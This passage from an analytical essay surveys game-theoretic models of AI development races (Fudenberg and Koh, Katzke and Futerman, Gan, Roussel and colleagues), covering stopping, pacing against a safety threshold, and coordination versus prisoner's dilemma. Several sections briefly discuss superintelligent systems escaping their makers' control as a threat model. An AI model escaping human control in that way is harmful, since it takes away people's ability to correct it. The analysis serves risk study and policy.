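At λ = 1, a firm also needs very little confidence that its rival will stop for stopping to be worthwhile. If it had to choose without seeing its rival's choice, it would lose 8.33 by racing against a rival that stopped and only 0.44 by stopping against one that raced. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the rival has more than about a 5% chance of stopping. In the one-shot table, the corresponding threshold was 78% at a 40% risk of disaster. The threshold is lower here mostly because racing forever at a constant hazard rate eventually makes disaster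 certain, so two firms that race have little left to compete for.

### What happens if each firm sees the other stop

In a real race the danger would probably grow as the technology advanced, and the firms would have to decide when to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find a limit, the stopping ceiling τ^R, by imagining a "representative firm" that always assumes its rival's technology will advance no further. While both firms race, this assumption is wrong, and the firm expects its profit to grow at rate α when the real rate is only α − β. It continues until the danger outweighs even this overestimated growth, and the level at which it first stops is τ^R.

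They prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier past this ceiling.

The proof works backwards. Suppose first that one firm has stopped at or below the ceiling and the other has just reached the ceiling. The second firm actually faces a frozen rival, and its gain from scaling is no greater than the hazard rate from here on, so it stops immediately by the test above.

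Now suppose that both firms reach the ceiling still racing, and that one of them plans to continue. If it stopped instead, its rival would see this and, as the first step showed, stop as well, ending the race. If it continues, its best outcome is that its rival stops at the same moment and leaves it to advance alone, and even this is worth less than stopping. If the rival also continues, the firm earns less than it would alone, and the danger may last longer. Continuing is therefore a mistake whatever the rival was planning.

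With a constant λ of 1, the ceiling in the exponential case is zero, and both firms stop at the start. When a firm stops, its rival follows at once, and the firm gets 10. If the firm instead kept racing for half a year after its rival had stopped, it would get 7.8. If both raced for half a year and then stopped, each would get 6.9.

In the one-shot table, both firms racing is still an equilibrium because neither can affect what the other does. When the rival can see the firm stop and respond, it will stop too, because it wants to do whatever the firm does, so neither needs a promise or a treaty. The result also holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops at the ceiling knows that the others will see it and stop in turn, until only one is left, and that one would rather stop too.

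Instant observation solves the coordination problem, but it doesn't help at λ = 0.45, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that saw its rival stop would carry on and get a payoff of 20, so neither firm can end the race by stopping first.

The result also requires stopping to be permanent, and it can fail if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped or if the rival might be one that never stops.

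### How far the race still goes

In the exponential case, the ceiling is the point where λ reaches α, where the dilemma ends and the coordination problem begins. The firms race throughout the dilemma before reaching this level, which isn't safe, or even good for the firms.

The next example shows what this costs when the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, with the other values as before. The figures are again calculated from the model's formulas, and the last column is per unit of each firm's initial profit.

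| Both firms stop | Years of racing | Hazard rate when they stop | Chance of disaster by then | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 10.0 |
| When it is best for the two together | 0.56 | 0.25 | 12% | 10.1 |
| At the ceiling | 2.29 | 0.50 | 53% | 8.7 |

Two firms that could sign a binding contract would stop after about seven months. Without a contract, even though each is rational and sees everything the other does, they go on for more than two years, run a risk of more than 50%, and end up worse off than if they had never raced.

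A firm with no competition would also take a large risk. Fudenberg and Koh define a lower limit on the frontier as the level at which a monopolist (a firm whose rival never got beyond level zero) would stop. No equilibrium ends below that level. The last firm still racing has a rival at or above level zero, and the model assumes that a more advanced rival never lowers a firm's proportional gain from scaling, so this firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms also could not agree to stop together earlier, because each would do better to wait an instant longer, see the other stop, and then go on alone.

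In the exponential case, the monopolist's stopping point is the same as the ceiling, because a firm gains α from advancing whatever its rival's position. The monopolist would also run a 53% risk of disaster, but its profit grows at 0.5 throughout, which is enough to make the risk worthwhile for the monopolist. Two competing firms run the same risk while their profit grows half as fast.

### Fiercer rivalry

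The two limits diverge when a firm's reason to advance depends on how close its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's "score contest", each firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is, and the strength of the rivalry, γ, determines how sharply the shares respond. The firms split the market evenly whatever they do when γ = 0, while a small lead wins most of the market when γ is high. The earnings from a given share also grow as the firms advance, at a rate of 0.3 in the example below.

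Two firms that are level each have half the market. A firm that moves slightly ahead raises its share at a proportional rate of γ/2, so its total gain from scaling is 0.3 + γ/2. The monopolist's gain shrinks as it pulls away from its stationary rival, because it already has nearly everybody as a customer. With the hazard rate again starting at 0.2 and growing at 0.4, the formulas give:

| Strength of rivalry, γ | Monopolist stops at | Ceiling τ^R | Chance of disaster by the monopolist's stop | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
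|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

If the two firms could choose a common stopping point, they would choose 1.01 at every strength of rivalry. As long as they stay level, each has half the market, however sensitive market shares are to a gap between them. Stronger rivalry therefore gains them nothing and only makes each firm more reluctant to stop.

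At γ = 1, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms race up to the ceiling. Once γ is above about 1.8, the firms stop at different times in the equilibrium they calculate, and the frontier ends up between the two limits. Fierce rivalry can lead one firm to stop early because a firm that is far ahead of its rival has little left to win and soon stops, while one that is only just ahead still has many customers to take. By dropping out early, the first firm loses the market but brings the danger to an end sooner. The firm that stops second does at least as well as the first, so each would prefer the other to stop first.

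### If the danger outlasts the race

All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If a disaster could come from a system already on sale, the firms would have to live with the risk after they stopped. Fudenberg and Koh discuss this case briefly, and it changes their conclusions a great deal. The firm now faces the present hazard rate whether it stops or not, so what counts against going on is only the increase. It stops when its gain from scaling falls to

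λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rate is rising.

If a technology were very dangerous but no longer getting more dangerous, the firms would have no reason to stop. Adding the same amount of danger at every level makes the race longer, because a firm that is likely to lose everything anyway has little to protect. In the exponential example, where the firms stopped after 2.29 years, they would now never stop. The hazard rate there grows at 0.4 a year, so the expression above stays below 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 gain from scaling.

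So "high risk makes firms want to stop" is true only of a risk that stopping removes.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the danger depends on both firms' technology, not just the leader's. If one firm stopped, the race would then be safer for the other. They conjecture that this could encourage the other to race for longer, which would weaken the main reason both stop. In the RAND model, however, a similar assumption makes restraint more likely.

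### The argument without the race

Other writers have arrived at the coordination problem with much less mathematics. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast with AI isn't clearly good even from a selfish point of view. She accepts that the people involved call it a race and act as if it were one, but thinks this doesn't settle whether they gain by racing.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, responds to an argument by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety. Ash had said that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them, whereas building AGI amounts to using it. He thought that a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival went ahead, so deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

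The post replies with a two-player game. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever wins loses control with probability p, and then both sides suffer a loss of D. Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than 0 when p is above

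W / (W + D).

When the probability of doom is above this threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, and Ash is right. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. Somebody who accepts that estimate and thinks doom is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good should want to stop if the other side would.

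The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still affects how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. With W at 1, D at 9 and p at 20%, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing to the rival were as bad as doom, it would need to be at least 80% sure. The game would still be a stag hunt, but two sides that dread losing to each other would have much more trouble stopping.

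One reader objected that winning might be worth far more to the decision-maker than the post supposes. Superintelligence could let someone live for a very long time instead of dying of old age, and someone who loses the race might still end up in a world that shares most of their values. The author replied that governments don't think about life extension when making these choices, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might well do so. A company head who hoped for a much longer life could have a W large enough to bring back the dilemma.

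The whole argument therefore depends on a ratio that nobody can observe and that people will estimate differently. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so that states are moving from a "Preemption" world, where racing is the only stable outcome, towards a "Trust" world, where stopping together is stable too. They cite an open letter from March 2023 that more than 30,000 people signed, asking for a six-month pause, and a poll in which about 60% of respondents supported it. The letter and poll are evidence of what researchers and the public fear, but a race depends on what the people running it think they would lose, and they may value the prize quite differently.

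### Using the racers' own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman try to avoid arguing about probabilities by starting from two assumptions made by those who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

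A nuclear-armed rival would see that it was about to lose its deterrent, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, the resulting system would be able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, and would threaten its own maker if it escaped control. The advantage would also have to come suddenly, since otherwise the rival could keep up or intervene in time, and control would be hardest during a sudden leap. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a handful of people enormous power over everyone else in the country.

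Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to give the 2 to the state that holds back, but the text makes sense only if the racing state gets it.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11%.

But the paper also describes a case in which the United States builds superintelligence even though it thinks doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control. This too is a coordination problem, since the United States would hold back if it were certain that China would do the same. But it would have to be more than 90% sure of China's restraint, compared with 11% in the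 table, so calling the situation a trust dilemma doesn't show that modest trust would be enough.

The argument is also aimed at people who believe that AI would give a sudden and decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to speed up economic growth or gradually improve its army can reject that assumption and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman think that a state could pursue a general lead in technology without a project to build superintelligence, and that other states could tell the two apart. But if ordinary commercial systems keep improving until they are superintelligent, there may be no separate project to give up.

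The argument is harder still to apply to firms. A firm doesn't have a nuclear deterrent to lose, and a rival firm won't bomb its data centres. The third danger, concentrated power, could even be an attraction, because the people deciding whether to race might be the ones who would hold that power. That leaves the loss of control as the danger that would give both firms a reason to stop.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side could bring the other along just by credibly committing to hold back if the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm at the ceiling doesn't need such a commitment, because its rival already knows it will follow. Two states that can't watch each other so closely would need a way to verify what the other was doing, and most of Katzke and Futerman's practical proposals are about verification.

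## The view that firms can hold to a safe pace without being made to

Instead of stopping, a firm could pace itself, developing only as fast as safety work advances and returning to full speed if its rival raced ahead. Dario Amodei called for pacing across the industry in September 2026. Later that month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to. They found that the firms can keep to a safe pace once racing is dangerous enough, although over a range of moderate risks they could also end up racing.

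### A race with a safety threshold

In this model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and each firm sees the other's capability immediately. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions are ready to handle.

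There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard rate depends on how far the frontier has passed it. The rate may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. As the distance grows, the rate never falls, and each equal step adds no more to it than the one before.

During a pause, systems that are already too capable for existing safety work remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with them. If the frontier is 0.3 above the threshold and the threshold rises at a rate g of 0.5, both firms have to pause for 0.6 units of time before the systems are safe.

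Profits work as they do in the exponential race where stopping is permanent, with α as the gain from scaling and β as the erosion. Here α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together and nothing goes wrong.

### What racing and pacing prescribe

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles, each specifying what both firms do from every position. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. The frontier moves faster than the threshold and gets ever further ahead of it, so disaster eventually comes.

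The pacing profile is more complicated:

- Firms that are level with each other race while they are below the threshold, because there is no risk there. When they reach it they slow to speed g and stay on it.
- Firms that are level and a little above the threshold pause until it catches up, then move along with it. If they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind its rival races until it draws level.
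- A firm that is ahead does whatever earns it the most, given that its rival is racing to catch up. It might wait at once, race a little further and then wait, or race for ever.

When two firms are far above the threshold, they race because a pause would be long and dangerous. The table uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2, and a hazard rate that rises by about 6.41 for each unit above the threshold. The payoffs follow from their formulas and are per unit of each firm's current profit.

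| Distance above the threshold | Length of the pause | Chance of disaster during the pause | Payoff from pausing, then pacing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 44% | 0.247 | 0.220 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 90% | 0.160 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 2 | over 99% | 0.111 | 0.114 |

The two payoffs are equal at a distance of about 0.65. Beyond that, two firms that follow the pacing profile will race until disaster. So the profile keeps firms safe if they start at or below the threshold, but it may not if they are already well past it.

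### Three levels of risk

The hazard rate changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the changing rate does. In the example, that value is 0.3448. Profit that grows at α − β = 1 under a constant hazard rate of 0.9 is also worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3448, so the effective hazard is 0.9.

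They then ask which profiles are Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium a firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold are now, and each firm's strategy is a best response from every possible position, including positions the firms would never reach if both did as expected. There are three cases:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
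|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | An equilibrium | Firms level on the threshold don't pace for ever in any Markov perfect equilibrium |
| From there to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both hold to the safe pace. If both leave the threshold at full speed, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but both face the effective hazard. Both firms prefer to race when the extra growth exceeds that hazard.

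An agreement to pace would then fail, because either firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does. A firm that races from a tie is always at the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both had raced. Its rival can get no further than it would in a race, so the rival can't take any more of the firm's profit.

The upper cutoff comes from a different situation, in which one firm is on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone decides whether there is any danger. It can pace and avoid the hazard, or race and make its profit grow faster by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress costs it β in either case, so β does not affect the choice. Above the cutoff, the leader gains by pacing for a while before it resumes racing, so "always race" is no longer a best response from every position.

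The band between the cutoffs has width (1 − g)β, and within it the firms may either race or hold to a safe pace. Rivalry creates this band, as it does in the race where stopping is permanent, and the band would vanish if β were zero.

Fudenberg and Koh say in their abstract that only pacing survives above the upper cutoff, but their theorem rules out only the racing profile there, and it does so because of what a leader on the threshold would do. A firm that is exactly level with a rival that always races still can't reduce the danger by slowing down. Other strategies that the theorem doesn't exclude might still lead such firms to race.

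### The same slowdown against two rivals

The example falls in the middle band because its effective hazard, 0.9, lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Pacing for ever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, to each firm, while racing is worth 0.3448, so both would rather pace.

Now suppose that one firm is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. What the slowdown is worth to the leader depends on what the rival does next:

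| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Paces until the rival draws level, and afterwards | Paces once it is level | 0.3699 |
| Races at once | Always races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the rival draws level, then races | Always races | 0.3396 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the last two figures, and the first follows from their formulas. In both the first and last rows, the leader slows down at the start and the rival races to catch up. Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the rival will pace once it has caught up. If the rival will keep racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and would have done better to race.

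The leader has to decide before it can see which kind of rival it faces. Even if it had observed the rival's past perfectly, it couldn't tell from that which equilibrium the two firms are in.

A large lead makes waiting less attractive. With these numbers, a leader on the threshold would rather race than wait if it is more than about 0.29 ahead, even if its rival would pace once it drew level, because waiting would take too long and the rival would be eroding the leader's profit throughout. So in the middle band, two firms can both follow the pacing profile and still race if one starts far enough ahead. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits however far behind its rival is.

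A follower in a pacing arrangement races because it faces no risk while it is below the threshold, and because catching up quickly shortens the leader's wait. A slower follower would make the leader less willing to hold back.

### Faster safety work, higher risk and patience

Faster safety work favours pacing, because a firm that can advance at speed 0.9 without risk gains little from advancing at speed 1. It also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull ahead of the safety threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong.

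With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the threshold and the example's values for α and β, the permanent pacing profile is not an equilibrium when g is below 0.1. Both profiles are equilibria when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only the pacing profile is an equilibrium when g is above 0.55.

However, faster safety work doesn't always get rid of the racing equilibrium. If the hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, the gain and the danger from racing both shrink as g approaches 1. With the example's profits and discount rate, the racing profile remains an equilibrium at every g if the hazard rate rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance, so the firms might still race even if safety research can advance almost as fast as they can.

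Higher risk favours pacing for the obvious reason. It lowers the value of racing and leaves the value of pacing on the threshold unchanged.

Patience also favours pacing, provided the hazard rate rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. The danger is then greatest late in a race, and a patient firm gives late danger more weight than an impatient one does. If the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff.

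### The threat of a renewed race

So far each firm has looked only at current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to each other's past behaviour, so each firm can threaten the other. Both firms pace, but if either ever departs from the agreed path, both race for ever. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger, and RAND's report on two countries racing to AGI considers a similar one.

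If the other firm responds at once, a firm that breaks away never builds up a lead. It gets the value of racing together, 0.3448 in the example, instead of 0.4. So it paces as long as pacing is worth at least as much as racing, and if it prefers racing, it can always race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat of an immediate response can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing beats racing, provided the hazard rate never rises above (1 − g)α.

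They need that limit because the threat is believable only if the firm that has to carry it out would want to race against a racing rival, from whatever position the firms have reached. At higher hazards, it may prefer to hold back instead of carrying out the threat. Pacing can still continue, because the pacing profile doesn't depend on this threat. Under that profile, if a firm moves slightly above the threshold, its rival races to catch up, and then both wait for safety and resume pacing.

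The result extends to more general profit functions than the exponential one, provided that the firms prefer pacing to racing at every capability level they would later reach. If racing became the better choice at some future level, each firm would know that the arrangement would end there, which would remove the threat that holds it together at earlier levels.

A practical objection is that carrying out the threat would severely harm both firms. Once the race had restarted, each would gain by agreeing to pace again, so a firm might doubt that its rival would race until disaster. A threat to race for a limited time would be easier to believe, and it would do less harm if someone set it off by mistake.

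Strategies that depend on the past can also support arrangements riskier than pacing. Suppose the hazard rate is constant above the threshold and lies in the middle band, and the discount rate and hazard rate sum to less than α. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can then take turns developing above the threshold, and that both earn more in expectation than they would by pacing. Each firm tolerates its rival's turn because its own will be profitable enough. The best arrangement for the firms may therefore be unsafe, and people outside the industry who bear part of the loss from a disaster have reason to object to it.

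### What holds in every equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh show that, in every equilibrium, two firms starting level on the threshold race for ever if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and they discount the future heavily enough. The second condition is demanding. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, while the example's discount rate is 3. For more patient firms, the theorem does not rule out other outcomes at low risk.

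They also find that a firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing, whatever its rival chooses, because it can count on the rival to look after its own interests. If the rival races on during the pause, it moves above the threshold and wants to avoid a disaster that would cost it all its future profits. It can do so by waiting for safety to catch up and then pacing, which also protects the firm that paused.

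The same argument can then start from that guarantee. If each firm knows that it can secure at least this much later, survival is worth more to it, so it has a stronger reason to avoid disaster now. Repeating the step raises the guarantee until it settles at a limit. An equilibrium with too high a chance of disaster couldn't give the firms that much, so the guarantee caps the chance of disaster by any given date. Where the guarantee is worth more than racing, no equilibrium has both firms racing forever.

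The guarantee requires a discount rate above α and safety progress at more than half of full speed. The second condition gives a rival that raced during the pause enough time to get back to safety before the firm that paused could catch up with the threshold. In the example, safety advances at exactly half of full speed (g = 1/2), so the guarantee does not cover it.

### When a pause can be withdrawn

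In Fudenberg and Koh's model from two months earlier, a firm that stopped could never start again. When the hazard rate was between α − β and α, the firms faced a prisoner's dilemma and neither would stop. The corresponding range in the new model is from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. As g approaches zero, a pacing firm nearly stops and the two ranges become the same. But in the new model, there is an equilibrium in this range in which both firms pace.

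The difference comes from being able to respond. Suppose that each firm had to choose at the start between pacing for ever and racing for ever. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the threshold, which keeps the effective hazard at 0.9, the example gives these payoffs:

| The firm's payoff | Rival paces for ever | Rival races for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces for ever | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races for ever | 0.417 | 0.345 |

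This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better in both columns. But a firm that starts racing earns 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing. A rival that can speed up again will do so, leaving the firm with 0.345, less than the 0.4 it had. A firm therefore has a reason to keep pacing when its rival can respond, though it could exploit a rival whose restraint was permanent.

At higher risk, being able to resume has the drawback that the threat of resuming could keep a race going past the stopping ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can start again, because the argument for it assumes that stopping is permanent.

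The same threat could also support a stop before the ceiling. The two firms in the irreversible model would have preferred such a stop but couldn't sustain it. Reversible stopping therefore widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions, and the outcome depends more on what the firms expect of each other.

The two models also differ in when the danger ends. In the irreversible model, it ends once both firms have stopped. If it continued at a steady level after that, they would have no reason to stop. In the new model, the danger persists during a pause, but pausing can still benefit the firms because safety research moves the threshold towards them. If that research stalled, two firms above the threshold would gain no safety by waiting.

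### More firms, uncertain risk and safety work by the firms themselves

The model has two equally capable firms, and adding a third could make a safe pace easier or harder to keep. If each rival eroded a firm's profit at the same rate β, the lower cutoff would fall to (1 − g)(α − 2β) and the upper one would not change. A race among three would be worse for all of them, so they would have a reason to pace at more levels of risk. But all three would have to take part, because a single firm racing above the threshold exposes the others to the danger.

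Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion from a model of three AI labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research while AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule held them all to the same share, set at the level best for the three jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

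When only one lab adopts that share, its rivals slow down only partway, and much of the danger remains. Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, because each bears a smaller part of the hazard its own speed adds.

Those figures describe a scenario in which Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each lab in his model also chooses one share for the whole period, so it can't speed up in response to a rival. This removes the threat that keeps firms at a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The 69 months are therefore a measure of how much a common rule could add when firms can't punish a rival for racing, and not evidence that firms would fail to slow down if they could.

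Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard rate and where the threshold is. In the example, the middle band lies between 0.5 and 1, so two firms whose estimates differ by a factor of two could think they were in different games. Actual estimates differ by more. Gan tries both a 25% and a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the higher figure implies a cumulative hazard nearly five times as large as the lower one does.

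A disagreement about the threshold could be just as damaging. If one firm thinks safety work has reached a capability of 0.3 and the other thinks it has only reached 0.2, the first can keep to the pace it believes is safe and still appear to its rival to be racing. With a grim trigger, that misunderstanding would start a permanent race.

Pacing might carry some risk too. If moving along the threshold carried a constant hazard, only the extra hazard of racing would count against racing. In the example, both firms would prefer to race if the hazard rate while pacing were above 0.4.

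The assumption that most needs testing may be that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. In Gan's model, this research uses the same chips as capability research and customer services, and quadrupling the computing power for safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. A firm that paid for more of this work could raise g and make pacing easier to sustain. But if its rival can use the results without paying for them, each firm has a reason to leave the work to the other.

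The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms choose how much to invest in safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This supports the idea that restraint can spread without a government requiring it. In this model a firm gains by binding itself to caution, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's middle band it needs to be free to speed up again.

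Slower development could also slow safety work, if researchers learn mostly by studying the newest systems. Suppose the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant 0.9, and safety work advances at speed 0.5 during a race but only 0.1 once the firms pace themselves by the safety work. Pacing would then be worth 1/(3 − 0.1), or 0.3448, exactly as much as racing.

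## What each firm stands to lose, and how firms differ

The views described so far disagree partly because they assume different payoffs. In the table where two firms each choose once, changing one assumption can turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma or leave the firms with nothing to coordinate.

### Whether a second racer adds danger

So far, the chance of disaster in the table has been the same whether one firm races or both do. This fits a danger that depends on a single unknown fact about the technology. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. That test settled the question, so a second country's test did not add to this danger.

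Other risks grow with the number of people who take them. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and each additional laboratory is another place they can escape from. Both examples come from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states and treats each one's attempt to use a new technology as a separate chance of disaster.

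The table can account for this by using a higher chance of disaster when both firms race than when only one does. The other payoffs don't change, so each firm still gets 1 if both stop.

| Chance of disaster with one racer, with two | Firm races alone | Firm stops, rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.96 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 | Coordination problem |
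| 0.2, 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | Chicken |
| 0.4, 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | Stopping is dominant |

In the third row, a firm still does better by racing if its rival stops. But if the rival races, the firm gets 0.48 by stopping and 0.42 by racing, so each firm wants to be the only one racing. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the one who swerves loses.

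A convincing promise to stop solves a coordination problem, but in Chicken it gives the rival a reason to race. A firm in Chicken gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop. There is also an equilibrium in which neither firm can tell which will give way, and each races with a probability of 77%. The chance of disaster is then about 46%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.6, although both could have had 1.

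In the last row, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither firm needs a promise from the other or even needs to know its plans.

Either of these games arises only if the second racer adds a great deal of danger. With these payoffs, a firm stops against a racing rival only if its own racing would cut the chance of survival by more than half. Two firms that each had a separate 20% chance of causing a disaster would have a 36% chance between them, which is far too low. Separate accidents alone would make a firm give way only if each firm's chance was above 50%. For the chance of disaster to rise from 20% with one racer to 65% with two, the firms would also have to make each other more reckless, for instance by cutting short their tests. If the firm left behind earned 0.9 instead of 0.6 without a disaster, a separate chance of between 25% and 33% for each firm would be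 enough to produce a game of chicken.

Fudenberg and Koh suspect that a race would last longer if the second firm added to the danger, while RAND's report predicts more restraint in that case. Both are right in a game of chicken, where one firm stops because its rival is racing, and the rival keeps racing because the danger has fallen.

The assumption matters just as much in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes count. The author accepts in a comment that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing might be the only equilibrium at high risk. For example, suppose that doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, that each side's AI has the same independent chance of escaping control, and that any escape means doom. The game is a stag hunt only when that chance is between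 10% and 11%, and above 11% each side should pause whatever the other does. If an escape by the loser's AI had only a 50% chance of causing doom, the stag hunt's upper limit would rise to 22%.

### The gap between the firms, and the cost of coming second

Firms at different levels of technology have different things to lose. Roussel and colleagues study this using two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that pauses takes the fullest precautions, which slow it down but make its win safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

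A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is above its cooperation threshold, and pauses against a racing rival if C is above its unilateral break threshold. Each state has its own thresholds, and comparing them gives four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, only racing is stable. In Trust, the states face a coordination problem. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

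The paper's formulas give the following ranges of C when the winner takes everything and luck plays a moderate part in the race:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | None | Above 2.16 |
| 60% | Below 1.11 | 1.11 to 1.53 | None | Above 1.53 |
| 80% | Below 0.27 | None | 0.27 to 1.81 | Above 1.81 |

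The coordination problem arises only in close races. It shrinks as the frontrunner pulls ahead and disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning is above about 64%.

The laggard is harder to hold back because its recklessness does harm only if it wins. When the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning if both firms pause or both race, a laggard that races alone raises its own chance of winning from 20% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%. A frontrunner that races alone raises its chance of winning by only 9 points and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 13%. So if C is 1, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard doesn't. Pausing lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 80% to 65%, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%.

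Coming second is also less bad if the loser keeps something. With two equal states and W at 0.7, each state pauses if the other does once C is above 0.23 instead of 0.76, and pauses alone once C is above 1.2 instead of 2.2.

The paper calls a pause a "moratorium", which is rather misleading because one of the two states always builds superintelligence, even if both pause. The paper also says that its measure of luck captures doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas more luck only makes the winner harder to predict.

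The 15% is a judgment informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues say that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In data they cite from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this magnitude, and respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. A figure of 15% is a reasonable choice from that range. But the respondents were estimating how likely AI is to end badly overall, while the model needs an estimate of how much more dangerous a winner is if it raced than if it paused.

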